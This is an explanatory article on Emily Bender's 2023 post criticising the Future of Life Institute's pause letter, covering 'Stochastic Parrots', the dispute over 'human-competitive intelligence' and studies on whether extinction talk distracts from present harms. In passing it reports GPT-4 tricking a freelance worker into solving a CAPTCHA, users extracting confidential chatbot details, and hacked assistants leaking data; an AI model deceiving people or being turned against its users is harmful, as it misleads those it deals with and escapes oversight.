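# Emily Bender's "Policy makers: Please don't fall for the distractions of #AIhype"

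## The pause letter and Bender's answer to it

"Policy makers: Please don't fall for the distractions of #AIhype" is a Medium blog post by the linguist Emily M. Bender, published in late March 2023 and addressed to legislators and officials. It responds to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had just made public. The letter asked for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems.

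Bender argued that the letter was hype and that such hype does damage. In her view, talk of AI that is "too powerful" exaggerates what the software is and distracts lawmakers from what companies and governments already do with it. She wanted lawmakers to look at the concentration of power, damage to the supply of reliable information, and automated systems that reproduce existing injustices.

This account of the post is based on press reports that quote it, a joint statement by Bender and her co-authors, and published replies. The fullest press report, Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, includes her appeal to policymakers not to waste time on "the fantasies of the techbros" and to listen instead to people who study how corporations and governments use technology to gather power.

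### The letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* gives the day as Tuesday 28 March, while eNCA's *Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* gives it as Wednesday 29 March. The letter was international news by the 29th.

The institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had unveiled GPT-4, its newest large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text), earlier that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, developers and independent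 experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The request was narrower than some headlines suggested. AI research in general could continue, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay in use.

The letter poses most of its warnings as four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us? Should we risk losing control of civilisation? The first two concern things that people could already see beginning in 2023, while the other two concern machines that did not exist. Just before the questions, the letter links the present to the future by saying that laboratories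 are in an "out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in its notes. Critics still read it as a letter about the apocalypse. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, they accused the institute of putting imagined catastrophes ahead of immediate problems such as racist or sexist bias.

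The pause got the attention, but the letter also contains a list of things for developers and policymakers to build whether or not anyone pauses:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
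- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical AI safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

Most of these proposals would be as useful against a discriminatory hiring tool as against a machine that escapes human control. The tracking of computing power and the research funding are aimed more at the second problem. The rest are not, which matters for any claim that the letter contained nothing to help people whom AI was already harming.

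The best-known signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Not all signatories thought that superintelligence was near. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, signed the letter, but VentureBeat reported that he still described himself as a sceptic who considers language models shallow. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, reports that he told a press conference that society is not ready for the negative uses of powerful tools. He also conceded that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions.

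Pranksters signed the letter as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, as Xi Jinping and as Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun before the Future of Life Institute cleaned up the list, Vice reported. Staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed, but nobody from OpenAI had. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Kahn (2023) covered it for *Fortune* on the morning of 29 March, and more than 1,800 two days later. The institute had 27,565 names by 5 May and eventually counted over 30,000.

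Musk's name affected the letter's reception more than any other. His foundation is a major donor to the institute, though the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk did not help draft the letter.

### Bender and *Stochastic Parrots*

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where she directs the master's programme in computational linguistics, the use of computers to study and process human language. Policymakers, from city officials to the United Nations, often consult her, according to the author page for a later book by Bender and Hanna. She had already been arguing in public against inflated claims about AI for some time when she answered the pause letter in March 2023. *Media*, the list of public writing on her university site, includes a *Seattle Times* article from May 2022 in which she urged readers not to be "dazzled"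 by claims of artificial intelligence.

She also had a more particular reason to answer. The Future of Life Institute opened its letter with a warning of "profound risks" from AI that has "human-competitive intelligence", and appealed to "extensive research" as support. A note to that sentence lists twelve works, and a paper of hers comes first. (The list is alphabetical, so the position means little.)

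In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models could be too big. Mitchell appears on the title page under the joke name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". She and Gebru worked on AI ethics at Google, which reportedly fired both of them over the paper.

Their first argument is about environmental harm. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The people harmed by such emissions are often not the people who benefit from the models. They asked why residents of the Maldives, which rising seas may cover, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

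"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that even a huge collection of web text does not represent everybody. OpenAI assembled the training text for GPT-2, an earlier model, by following links from the forum site Reddit, where 67% of American users in a 2016 survey were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the skew worse. The builders of another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", which will have excluded pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another as well as pornography. Models trained on such text pick up its stereotypes. The datasets are also too large for anyone to document afterwards, so outsiders cannot trace the source of a harm or hold anybody to account for it.

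The argument behind the title is that a language pairs forms (sounds, letters, signs) with meanings, but training text contains only the forms. A language model therefore works, in the authors' words, by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Bender later explained the phrase in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the output need not copy the training text word for word. The authors drew on the image of the bird, but Bender now thinks the verb "to parrot", to repeat back without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor.

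On this account, fluent output is dangerous because readers cannot help treating it as something a person meant. Bender and colleagues gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software rendered his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", in Hebrew as "attack them". They also described how extremists could fill recruitment forums with machine-written posts to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people. These concerns were foresighted, since the paper was written in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Most language models were then components inside other software, such as speech recognition, and Bender recalls that she and her colleagues felt on "thin ice" discussing systems that generate text for people to read.

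Their recommendations were mostly for researchers: to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, to collect only as much data as they have the budget to document, to imagine how a project might fail before starting it, and to look for methods that do not depend on ever larger models. They also raised the idea of watermarking synthetic text and asked whether policy could regulate its use.

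The letter's citation of the paper was partly justified. Both documents object to a rush towards larger models and mention watermarking, and the 2021 paper warns of "extreme harms" from software that imitates people convincingly. But the paper attributes those harms to systems that understand nothing and that people wrongly credit with understanding. It also names hype as a hazard because it misleads the public and researchers about what the models can do. The paper therefore supports the mention of "profound risks" in the letter's opening sentence but contradicts that sentence's description of AI systems as having "human-competitive intelligence".

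All four authors replied jointly on 31 March, after Bender's post, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They attributed the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* includes the endorsement.

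### The terms of the dispute

*Present harms* are those that AI systems already cause. Bender (2023) listed the ones she means in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, which she gave to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in October 2023. They include synthetic text and images polluting the information people rely on, discrimination in housing, employment and the justice system, surveillance, the exploitation of workers, water use and carbon emissions, and the replacement of skilled jobs with precarious gig work.

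*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the same testimony Bender described it as the idea that AI "might become sentient and turn on us", which is much narrower. The usual definition does not require AI to be conscious or hostile, or even more advanced than today's systems. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cites, argued in 2022 that AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change, and so add to existential risk without coming near human intelligence. The two kinds of danger are different, but they overlap more than either camp tends to acknowledge.

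*Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It appeals to people because, if humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet. The term comes up constantly in this quarrel because critics regard the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation. Computing, in its account of Gebru's criticisms, describes longtermism as a philosophy that "discounts current issues", which is a critic's description. A longtermist can believe that people alive today matter as much as anyone else and still spend most of a budget on the future. Bender and her co-authors objected to that spending.

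*AI hype* is Bender's term for claims that exaggerate what AI systems are or can do. Such claims are typically sales pitches, but her use of the term is distinctive in also covering warnings, because calling a product dangerously powerful also implies that it is powerful. On this view, Musk's signature on the pause letter could encourage the same false belief as an advertisement for ChatGPT, whatever his motives.

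The charge of *distraction* is that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Bender's title combines it with the charge of hype, but the two need different evidence, because a warning can be exaggerated without distracting anyone, and an accurate one can still take attention from something more urgent.

### First readers

The post spread quickly among specialists. On the evening of 29 March, a member of several mailing lists run by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, circulated a news story about the letter with the comment that it "speaks for itself". Rehm (2023), a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, replied at 08:27 the next morning, Central European time, that the letter was "nothing but hype". He recommended Bender's post, which he described as the essence of a longer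 dissection on Twitter. His reply came less than twenty hours after the *Fortune* story, when it was still 29 March in Seattle.

The first dismissal came an hour and forty minutes later. Young (2023), introducing himself as perhaps "only" a techbro, called the post an "ivory tower fluff piece". He wrote that someone who finds an unexploded mine does not wait for peer-reviewed confirmation that mines were laid in the area before telling his family not to step on it, even if this one is probably harmless. This is a fair argument for acting before there is proof, provided there is some sign of danger. In her answer to the letter, Bender said there was no such sign, and that the people who said they saw one had misunderstood what a language model is.

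## Bender's objections to the letter and the replies

### "Human-competitive intelligence"

The dispute begins with the letter's opening sentence, which cites *Stochastic Parrots* on "human-competitive intelligence". Gebru said of the institute, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" In remarks reported by Computing, she said one of the paper's main points is that claiming such intelligence for language models causes some of their worst harm.

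Bender overstated this slightly, since she and her colleagues did not list hype separately when they summed up the drawbacks of ever larger models. But they did write that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when such models pass comprehension tests.

Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That rule is reasonable, but the citation breaks it because the disputed phrase is in the cited sentence. Josh Gellers (2023), a political scientist, called the complaint "nit-picky" in his essay *Open Letter, Closed Minds*. He argued that virtually all AI ethicists would accept the claim that "AI systems…pose profound risks to society and humanity". No doubt they would, but his ellipsis omits "with human-competitive intelligence", the words Gebru objected to. The citation was a mistake,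 though the institute could have fixed it by deleting those three words.

The institute based its claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" on OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 and an early study of the model by researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, objected in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that this took OpenAI at its word. GPT-4 had done well in the American bar and medical licensing exams, but they argued that tests designed for humans are a poor measure of how useful a model is in the real world. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that also makes it look more powerful than it is.

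In its 31 March FAQ, the Future of Life Institute answered the question "Doesn't your letter just fuel AI hype?" by repeating that AI systems were human-competitive at a wide variety of tasks. This claim is narrower than the one about intelligence, and it is compatible with Bender's theory. She and her co-authors wrote in 2021 that a large model might manipulate language well enough to "cheat its way through" tests of understanding. The two sides could therefore have agreed on the test scores and still disagreed about what they meant.

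The institute also conceded that it might be mistaken in expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that competes with the best humans at almost any task. For readers who considered AGI hype, it offered three examples of danger from existing systems. Researchers had shown that a drug-design model could design biochemical weapons. GPT-4 had tricked a freelance worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. A man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. These examples are better than the letter's opening sentence because none of them depends on human-level intelligence. The last resembles the danger *Stochastic Parrots* warned of, that people would treat machine output as if somebody meant it.

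### "Digital minds"

Bender accepted that laboratories were in an out-of-control race but rejected the letter's description of what they were racing to build. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes her as saying that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'" and that no laboratory was developing one.

The institute did not define a digital mind, argue that GPT-4 was one, or call AI sentient or conscious in the letter, although Popular Science wrote that some of the letter's backers feared sentient machines like those in *The Matrix*. Bender was right that the phrase "digital minds" assumed something nobody had shown. But the warning about unpredictable and uncontrollable systems does not depend on that assumption, since nobody can reliably predict or control a financial market, which has no mind.

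Her more practical objection was to the idea that no one can understand or control language models. According to Computing's summary, she argued that companies could control the models by limiting the data sources they can access and by adding guardrails before launch instead of afterwards. People could also understand the models if companies disclosed the training data and the design of the network. OpenAI had kept such details of GPT-4 secret, citing the danger of malicious use as one reason. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worried that the letter's warning about propaganda would give companies another excuse for secrecy.

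Disclosure would help but would not be enough. When a company trains a language model, software adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to make the model better at predicting text. No programmer writes the rules the model ends up following. The architecture shows how the parameters combine, and the training data shows what the software fitted them to, but an outsider who has both still has to work out what the model learned.

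An example in the 2021 paper suggests that openness is not enough for researchers to understand a model. Google's BERT was small by later standards, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and researchers had broad access to it. They still needed a subfield, nicknamed "BERTology", to study what BERT and its relatives had learned about the structure of language. GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 500 times as many parameters. Bender and her co-authors urged researchers to put more effort into "understanding how machines are achieving the tasks in question", which they would have had little reason to do if openness were sufficient. Even if OpenAI had published all of GPT-4's training text, outsiders would have had far too much of it to document.

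Access does let people discover things that secrecy makes harder to find. For example, researchers who altered the test questions given to BERT-like models found that the models had been relying on accidental clues in the wording.

Narayanan and Kapoor noted that users had already extracted confidential details about almost every chatbot on the market. This suggests that chatbots were harder to control reliably than Bender's summary implied, though it does not refute her complaint that companies added guardrails too late.

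Both sides wanted more transparency. The Future of Life Institute's letter had asked laboratories to make existing systems more "interpretable" and "transparent". The institute's follow-up brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (12 April 2023), opens with a complaint from Catelijne Muller, a European policy adviser, that nobody outside the companies knows what the systems are trained on. Bender made the stronger argument about minds, but the institute was more convincing about understanding.

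### The institute's motives

Bender also objected to the people behind the letter. She called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist operation". Gellers reports that Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, publicly denied this, and that Bender responded by asking who his funders were and telling him to "stop publishing alarmist open letters". In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the institute still rejects any affiliation with longtermism or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that includes many longtermists.

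PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, and describes the foundation as the institute's largest listed donor. But InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $665.8 million that year, about 160 times as much.

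Buterin's gift was unconditional, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Funding* page, part of it serves as an endowment. The institute says it takes no money from AI companies and that no donor has a role in its decisions except Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board.

Bender's description had some basis. The entry *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, gives the institute's purpose as reducing existential risk from powerful technologies. Brakel himself was the last person to edit one version of the entry, in December 2022. The forum also records a $1.9 million grant to the institute from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. The institute later described its work to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in similar terms.

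None of this makes the institute longtermist. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so even people who give no weight to future generations have reason enough to worry about it. But the institute's denial of affiliation with longtermism doesn't rule out shared priorities.

Gellers called the criticism of the institute's associations an ad hominem attack, one directed at the speaker instead of the argument. He was right that such criticism cannot refute the letter, because a claim about AI can be true even if Elon Musk pays to publicise it. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, told Popular Science that longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, attracted billionaires to the idea and then panicked when companies started building it. Even if this is true, people who helped to create a danger may still describe it accurately.

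The institute's interests still matter to how far the public should trust its choice of priorities. The letter offered little argument and many famous signatories. When an organisation asks the public to rely on authority, the public can reasonably ask who chose the message and what they wanted. Margaret Mitchell made this sort of objection when she told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that benefit the institute's supporters.

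Gellers also broke his own rule when he explained the critics' hostility by saying that "they want the credit" and joked about the furniture they buy with consulting fees from big technology companies. Bender may well have resented others getting attention for a subject she had worked on for years, but that wouldn't make her objections to the phrases "digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence" any better or worse.

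### Remedies and accountability

Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, complained that there were "no literal proposals" in the moratorium, Computing reported. That is true of the pause taken alone, but the authors of *Stochastic Parrots* found measures to endorse elsewhere in the letter, watermarking among them. In the joint statement, which Fox Business quotes, they added that they had proposed such things in 2021. ("Proposed" is generous, since they had only asked whether watermarking was possible.)

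Bender and her co-authors disagreed more deeply with the institute about who causes the harm. The institute had warned of "AI-caused harm" and of "dramatic economic and political disruptions" that AI would bring about, and had asked for time for society to adapt. Bender and her co-authors rejected the idea that AI itself was to blame and that the public should have to adapt to it. PC Gamer reproduces their own list of dangers: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few, an explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They wrote that the race to build larger models is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", because companies chose it for profit and could choose otherwise.

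This is a good criticism of the letter's wording, since a lawmaker who thinks of AI as something that happens to society has nobody to fine. It is a weaker criticism of what the institute wanted done. The letter states that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such important decisions, and it calls for liability, although it leaves open who should be liable.

The institute answered that question in *Policymaking in the Pause*. It wanted to make developers of general-purpose AI *strictly liable*, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. It also wanted *joint and several* liability where a developer had authorised another company's use of its system, so a victim could claim the full amount from either. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify high-risk systems before release. The brief's first example of why auditing is needed is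 a credit-scoring system that discriminates against ethnic groups. The brief also recommends recording incidents such as the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error.

These measures address present harms and put the cost on companies. The institute listed "the AI system itself" among the parties who might be at fault, which is the confusion the joint statement warned about, but it did not propose punishing software.

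A difference remained over labour and data. None of the brief's seven headings concerns pay for the people who filter toxic material for AI companies, or compensation for artists whose work companies used without permission. A pause would not have helped these people either, because it would have applied only to training new models. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point and suggested a tax on AI companies to fund the arts.

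The two sides still agreed on some policies after the dispute. The Future of Life Institute's (2024) response to the US Senate's plans for AI policy has separate chapters on liability, deepfakes and watermarking. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* goes further and endorses a liability proposal from the AI Now Institute, which is on Bender's side of the field. The letter also cites Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, who defended it to Reuters.

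### Which risks come first

The two sides agreed on remedies but not on what lawmakers should think about. Bender still wanted lawmakers to ignore warnings about AI that is "too powerful".

In its FAQ, the institute replied "Absolutely not" to the suggestion that it was unconcerned about present harms. It named discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, damage to workers, weapons and environmental degradation, a list close to Bender's. It said it had supported the EU's AI Act, arms control for autonomous weapons and the US Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI, which is a campaign against AI hype. It concluded that present and future risks are "not mutually exclusive challenges".

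That is true, but it does not answer Bender, who claimed that one concern wastes time policymakers need for the other, not that the two were logically incompatible. A parliament can pass laws on both, but a legislator with one free afternoon for AI has to decide whom to invite. The institute showed that it cared about present harms, but neither side offered evidence in March 2023 of how the letter affected everyone else's attention.

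The institute has since done more work on harms that are already happening. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies on dangerous AI companion apps, to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm. It is hard to call the institute indifferent to living people today, but this later work doesn't show how it weighed its priorities three years earlier.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute over the letter as a sign of an emerging "identity-based conflict" between those most worried about AI's current effects and those most worried about its future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit neatly into either group. They agreed that the letter was right to raise misinformation, work and safety, but argued that in each case the institute had chosen a speculative version of an existing problem.

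| The letter's fear | The harm Narayanan and Kapoor consider real | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines flood the public with propaganda | People trust plausible text that is false | CNET drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 |
| Machines take all the jobs | AI companies gain power over workers | People who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour |
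| Humans lose control of civilisation | Attackers exploit weaknesses in existing models | A hacked personal assistant could leak private data or spread a worm |

Their conclusion resembles Bender's, and they recommended her work to their readers, but they were more sceptical than she was about the risk of propaganda. They argued that writing disinformation is easy but distributing it is hard, and that nobody had yet made prominent use of the available open models for this purpose. By Computing's account, Bender accepted the letter's warning that language models could spread propaganda, and *Stochastic Parrots* contains a similar warning about extremist recruiters.

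Narayanan and Kapoor were also more willing to discuss the distant future. They recognised "the need to think about the long-term impact of AI", but said that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen" from more urgent risks. When Bender testified to Congress later that year, she made no such concession about existential risk and contrasted "fantasy scenarios" with "real-world risks and harms".

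Narayanan and Kapoor's most distinctive objection was to using a pause. The institute had compared AI to human cloning and other technologies that society had halted. They replied that language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, that the knowledge is widespread, and that a four-gigabyte model roughly as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. They preferred to regulate each application through product safety and consumer protection law, because a search engine and a medical adviser can do different kinds of damage.

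The laptop example is strong evidence that nobody can recall a model once it has spread, but weaker evidence against the pause, which concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Policymaking in the Pause*, the institute pointed out that training such models took thousands of specialised chips running for months, which few companies could afford and which governments could monitor. But GPT-3 was one of the largest models in the world in 2020, and less than three years later people were running a comparable model at home. Even a successful pause on the largest models would only have delayed that kind of spread.

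## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Neither side had evidence on this question in March 2023. Researchers have since collected fairly good evidence about the general public, but much less about policymakers, the people Bender was addressing.

### What would have to be true

The distraction claim holds only if attention is limited, so that an hour spent on extinction leaves an hour less for other subjects. That hour must also come from time that would have gone to present harms, though a parliament could just as well take it from farming or pensions. Finally, policy must follow attention, because a hearing protects people only if it leads to a change in law or budget.

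The idea that attention is limited is the easiest of these to accept. In a July 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that institutions have only so much attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. But they worried about neglect of climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, not biased hiring software. They could be right about that even if Bender is wrong that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms.

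People can also easily mistake a smaller share of attention for less attention overall. In an invented example, a parliament holds 10 hearings on AI in one year, 8 of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it holds 40, 20 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number has risen from 8 to 20.

Neither figure measures the effect of the warnings, because ChatGPT would have led to more hearings anyway. If the parliament would have held 30 hearings without the warnings, 24 of them on present harms, then the warnings reduced the number of hearings on present harms by 4. If it would have held only 15, with 12 on present harms, then the warnings added 8. Researchers have to estimate how many hearings would have taken place without the warnings.

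### The argument in philosophers' hands

The best-known statement of the claim after Bender's is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive. Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned this and similar pieces into a formal argument. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly a reply from one side of the quarrel. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

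- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI

A second premise states that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute every step of the distraction argument. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the growth in funding and the worry about extinction. They add that executives had power over policy long before anyone discussed extinction, and that those in tobacco and energy used it to play risks down. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which they cite as evidence that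 companies don't use future risks to avoid dealing with present harms.

The point about ChatGPT is persuasive. The Gemini example is weak, because a company that has embarrassed itself in public has to respond, whatever it tells legislators in private. Swoboda and colleagues also ask critics to show all four effects, but Bender's argument only requires that politicians write laws about imaginary machines instead of real ones.

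They object to the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum and that a rule against a present harm may also reduce a future one. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider this useless, and a regulator with a small staff would then have to choose.

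If attention does have to go to one or the other, it isn't obvious that present harms should come first. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle, while its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that could kill everybody.

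One objection is that, on this principle, any sufficiently frightening story would deserve attention. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on whether those experts are credible, which Bender denies. But Price is right that "distraction" is a criticism only if the new subject deserves less attention than the old one. He also recommends handling both kinds of risk together, partly because having separate specialists for each would waste limited money.

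### What the public thinks

The best experiments on the claim are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not fit them to the results.

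Participants in one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

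The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. After reading the headlines, people still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

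One result points the other way. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and anyone who runs that many tests will get some striking results by luck, so they adjusted for this. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.)

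The third study was partly a check on such results, and it found a small difference in the opposite direction (0.11, with an adjusted p-value of 0.67). It deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in the second study, and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. But its participants were all American, while half of the second study's were British. The drop in the second study was probably due to chance, though there could be a real effect among British people. The paper's title makes a slightly stronger claim than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

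Participants could also give every danger a high score, because rating one highly didn't require them to rate another lower. Legislators have a fixed number of committee days, foundations have budgets, and editors have to leave stories out. They could be as worried as ever about discrimination and still give it less time, money or space. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention are affected.

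A later survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose between messages about AI. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of six themes.

The survey measures persuasion, not distraction, but it makes it harder to believe that extinction talk has captivated the public. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations and take extinction seriously. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This is almost the reverse of what Bender feared, because it uses present harms to draw attention to future ones. They also note that elites and institutions mostly decide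 policy on issues the public doesn't rank highly. So if extinction talk distracts anyone who influences policy, it is more likely to be officials than voters.

### News, searches and grants

Existential risk is a minority subject in the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles reporting harms or risks from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count under several headings.

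| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

A language model did the sorting, and when the researchers checked a sample, they judged about 15% of its labels plainly wrong. The figures are also totals for the whole period, so they cannot show whether coverage of one subject reduced coverage of another. Still, if editors had abandoned present harms to cover extinction, the totals would look very different. The environment, the first danger that *Stochastic Parrots* discussed, is the exception, since existential risk got almost four times as much coverage.

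Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald. Grunewald said he looked for evidence because almost everyone else was merely asserting an answer. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics.

Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. The largest effect was on searches for Emily M. Bender. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for her rose by 0.4, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.59. Searches for Timnit Gebru and for "algorithmic bias" rose by about 0.2, but both intervals include zero. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

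This doesn't mean the pause letter helped Bender's cause. Journalists who covered the letter quoted her, so the same article could have led readers to look up both her and the letter. People can also look up a critic without caring about what she criticises. Grunewald admits that his model leaves out other influences of this sort and calls the result weak evidence.

He also found that critics such as Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers faster around or after the spring of 2023. Again, the quarrel itself may have attracted people.

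The grants are more interesting because it is harder to divide money between causes than curiosity. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its previous grant to the league, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years. It also gave Gebru's institute DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after a previous grant of $1 million over three. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

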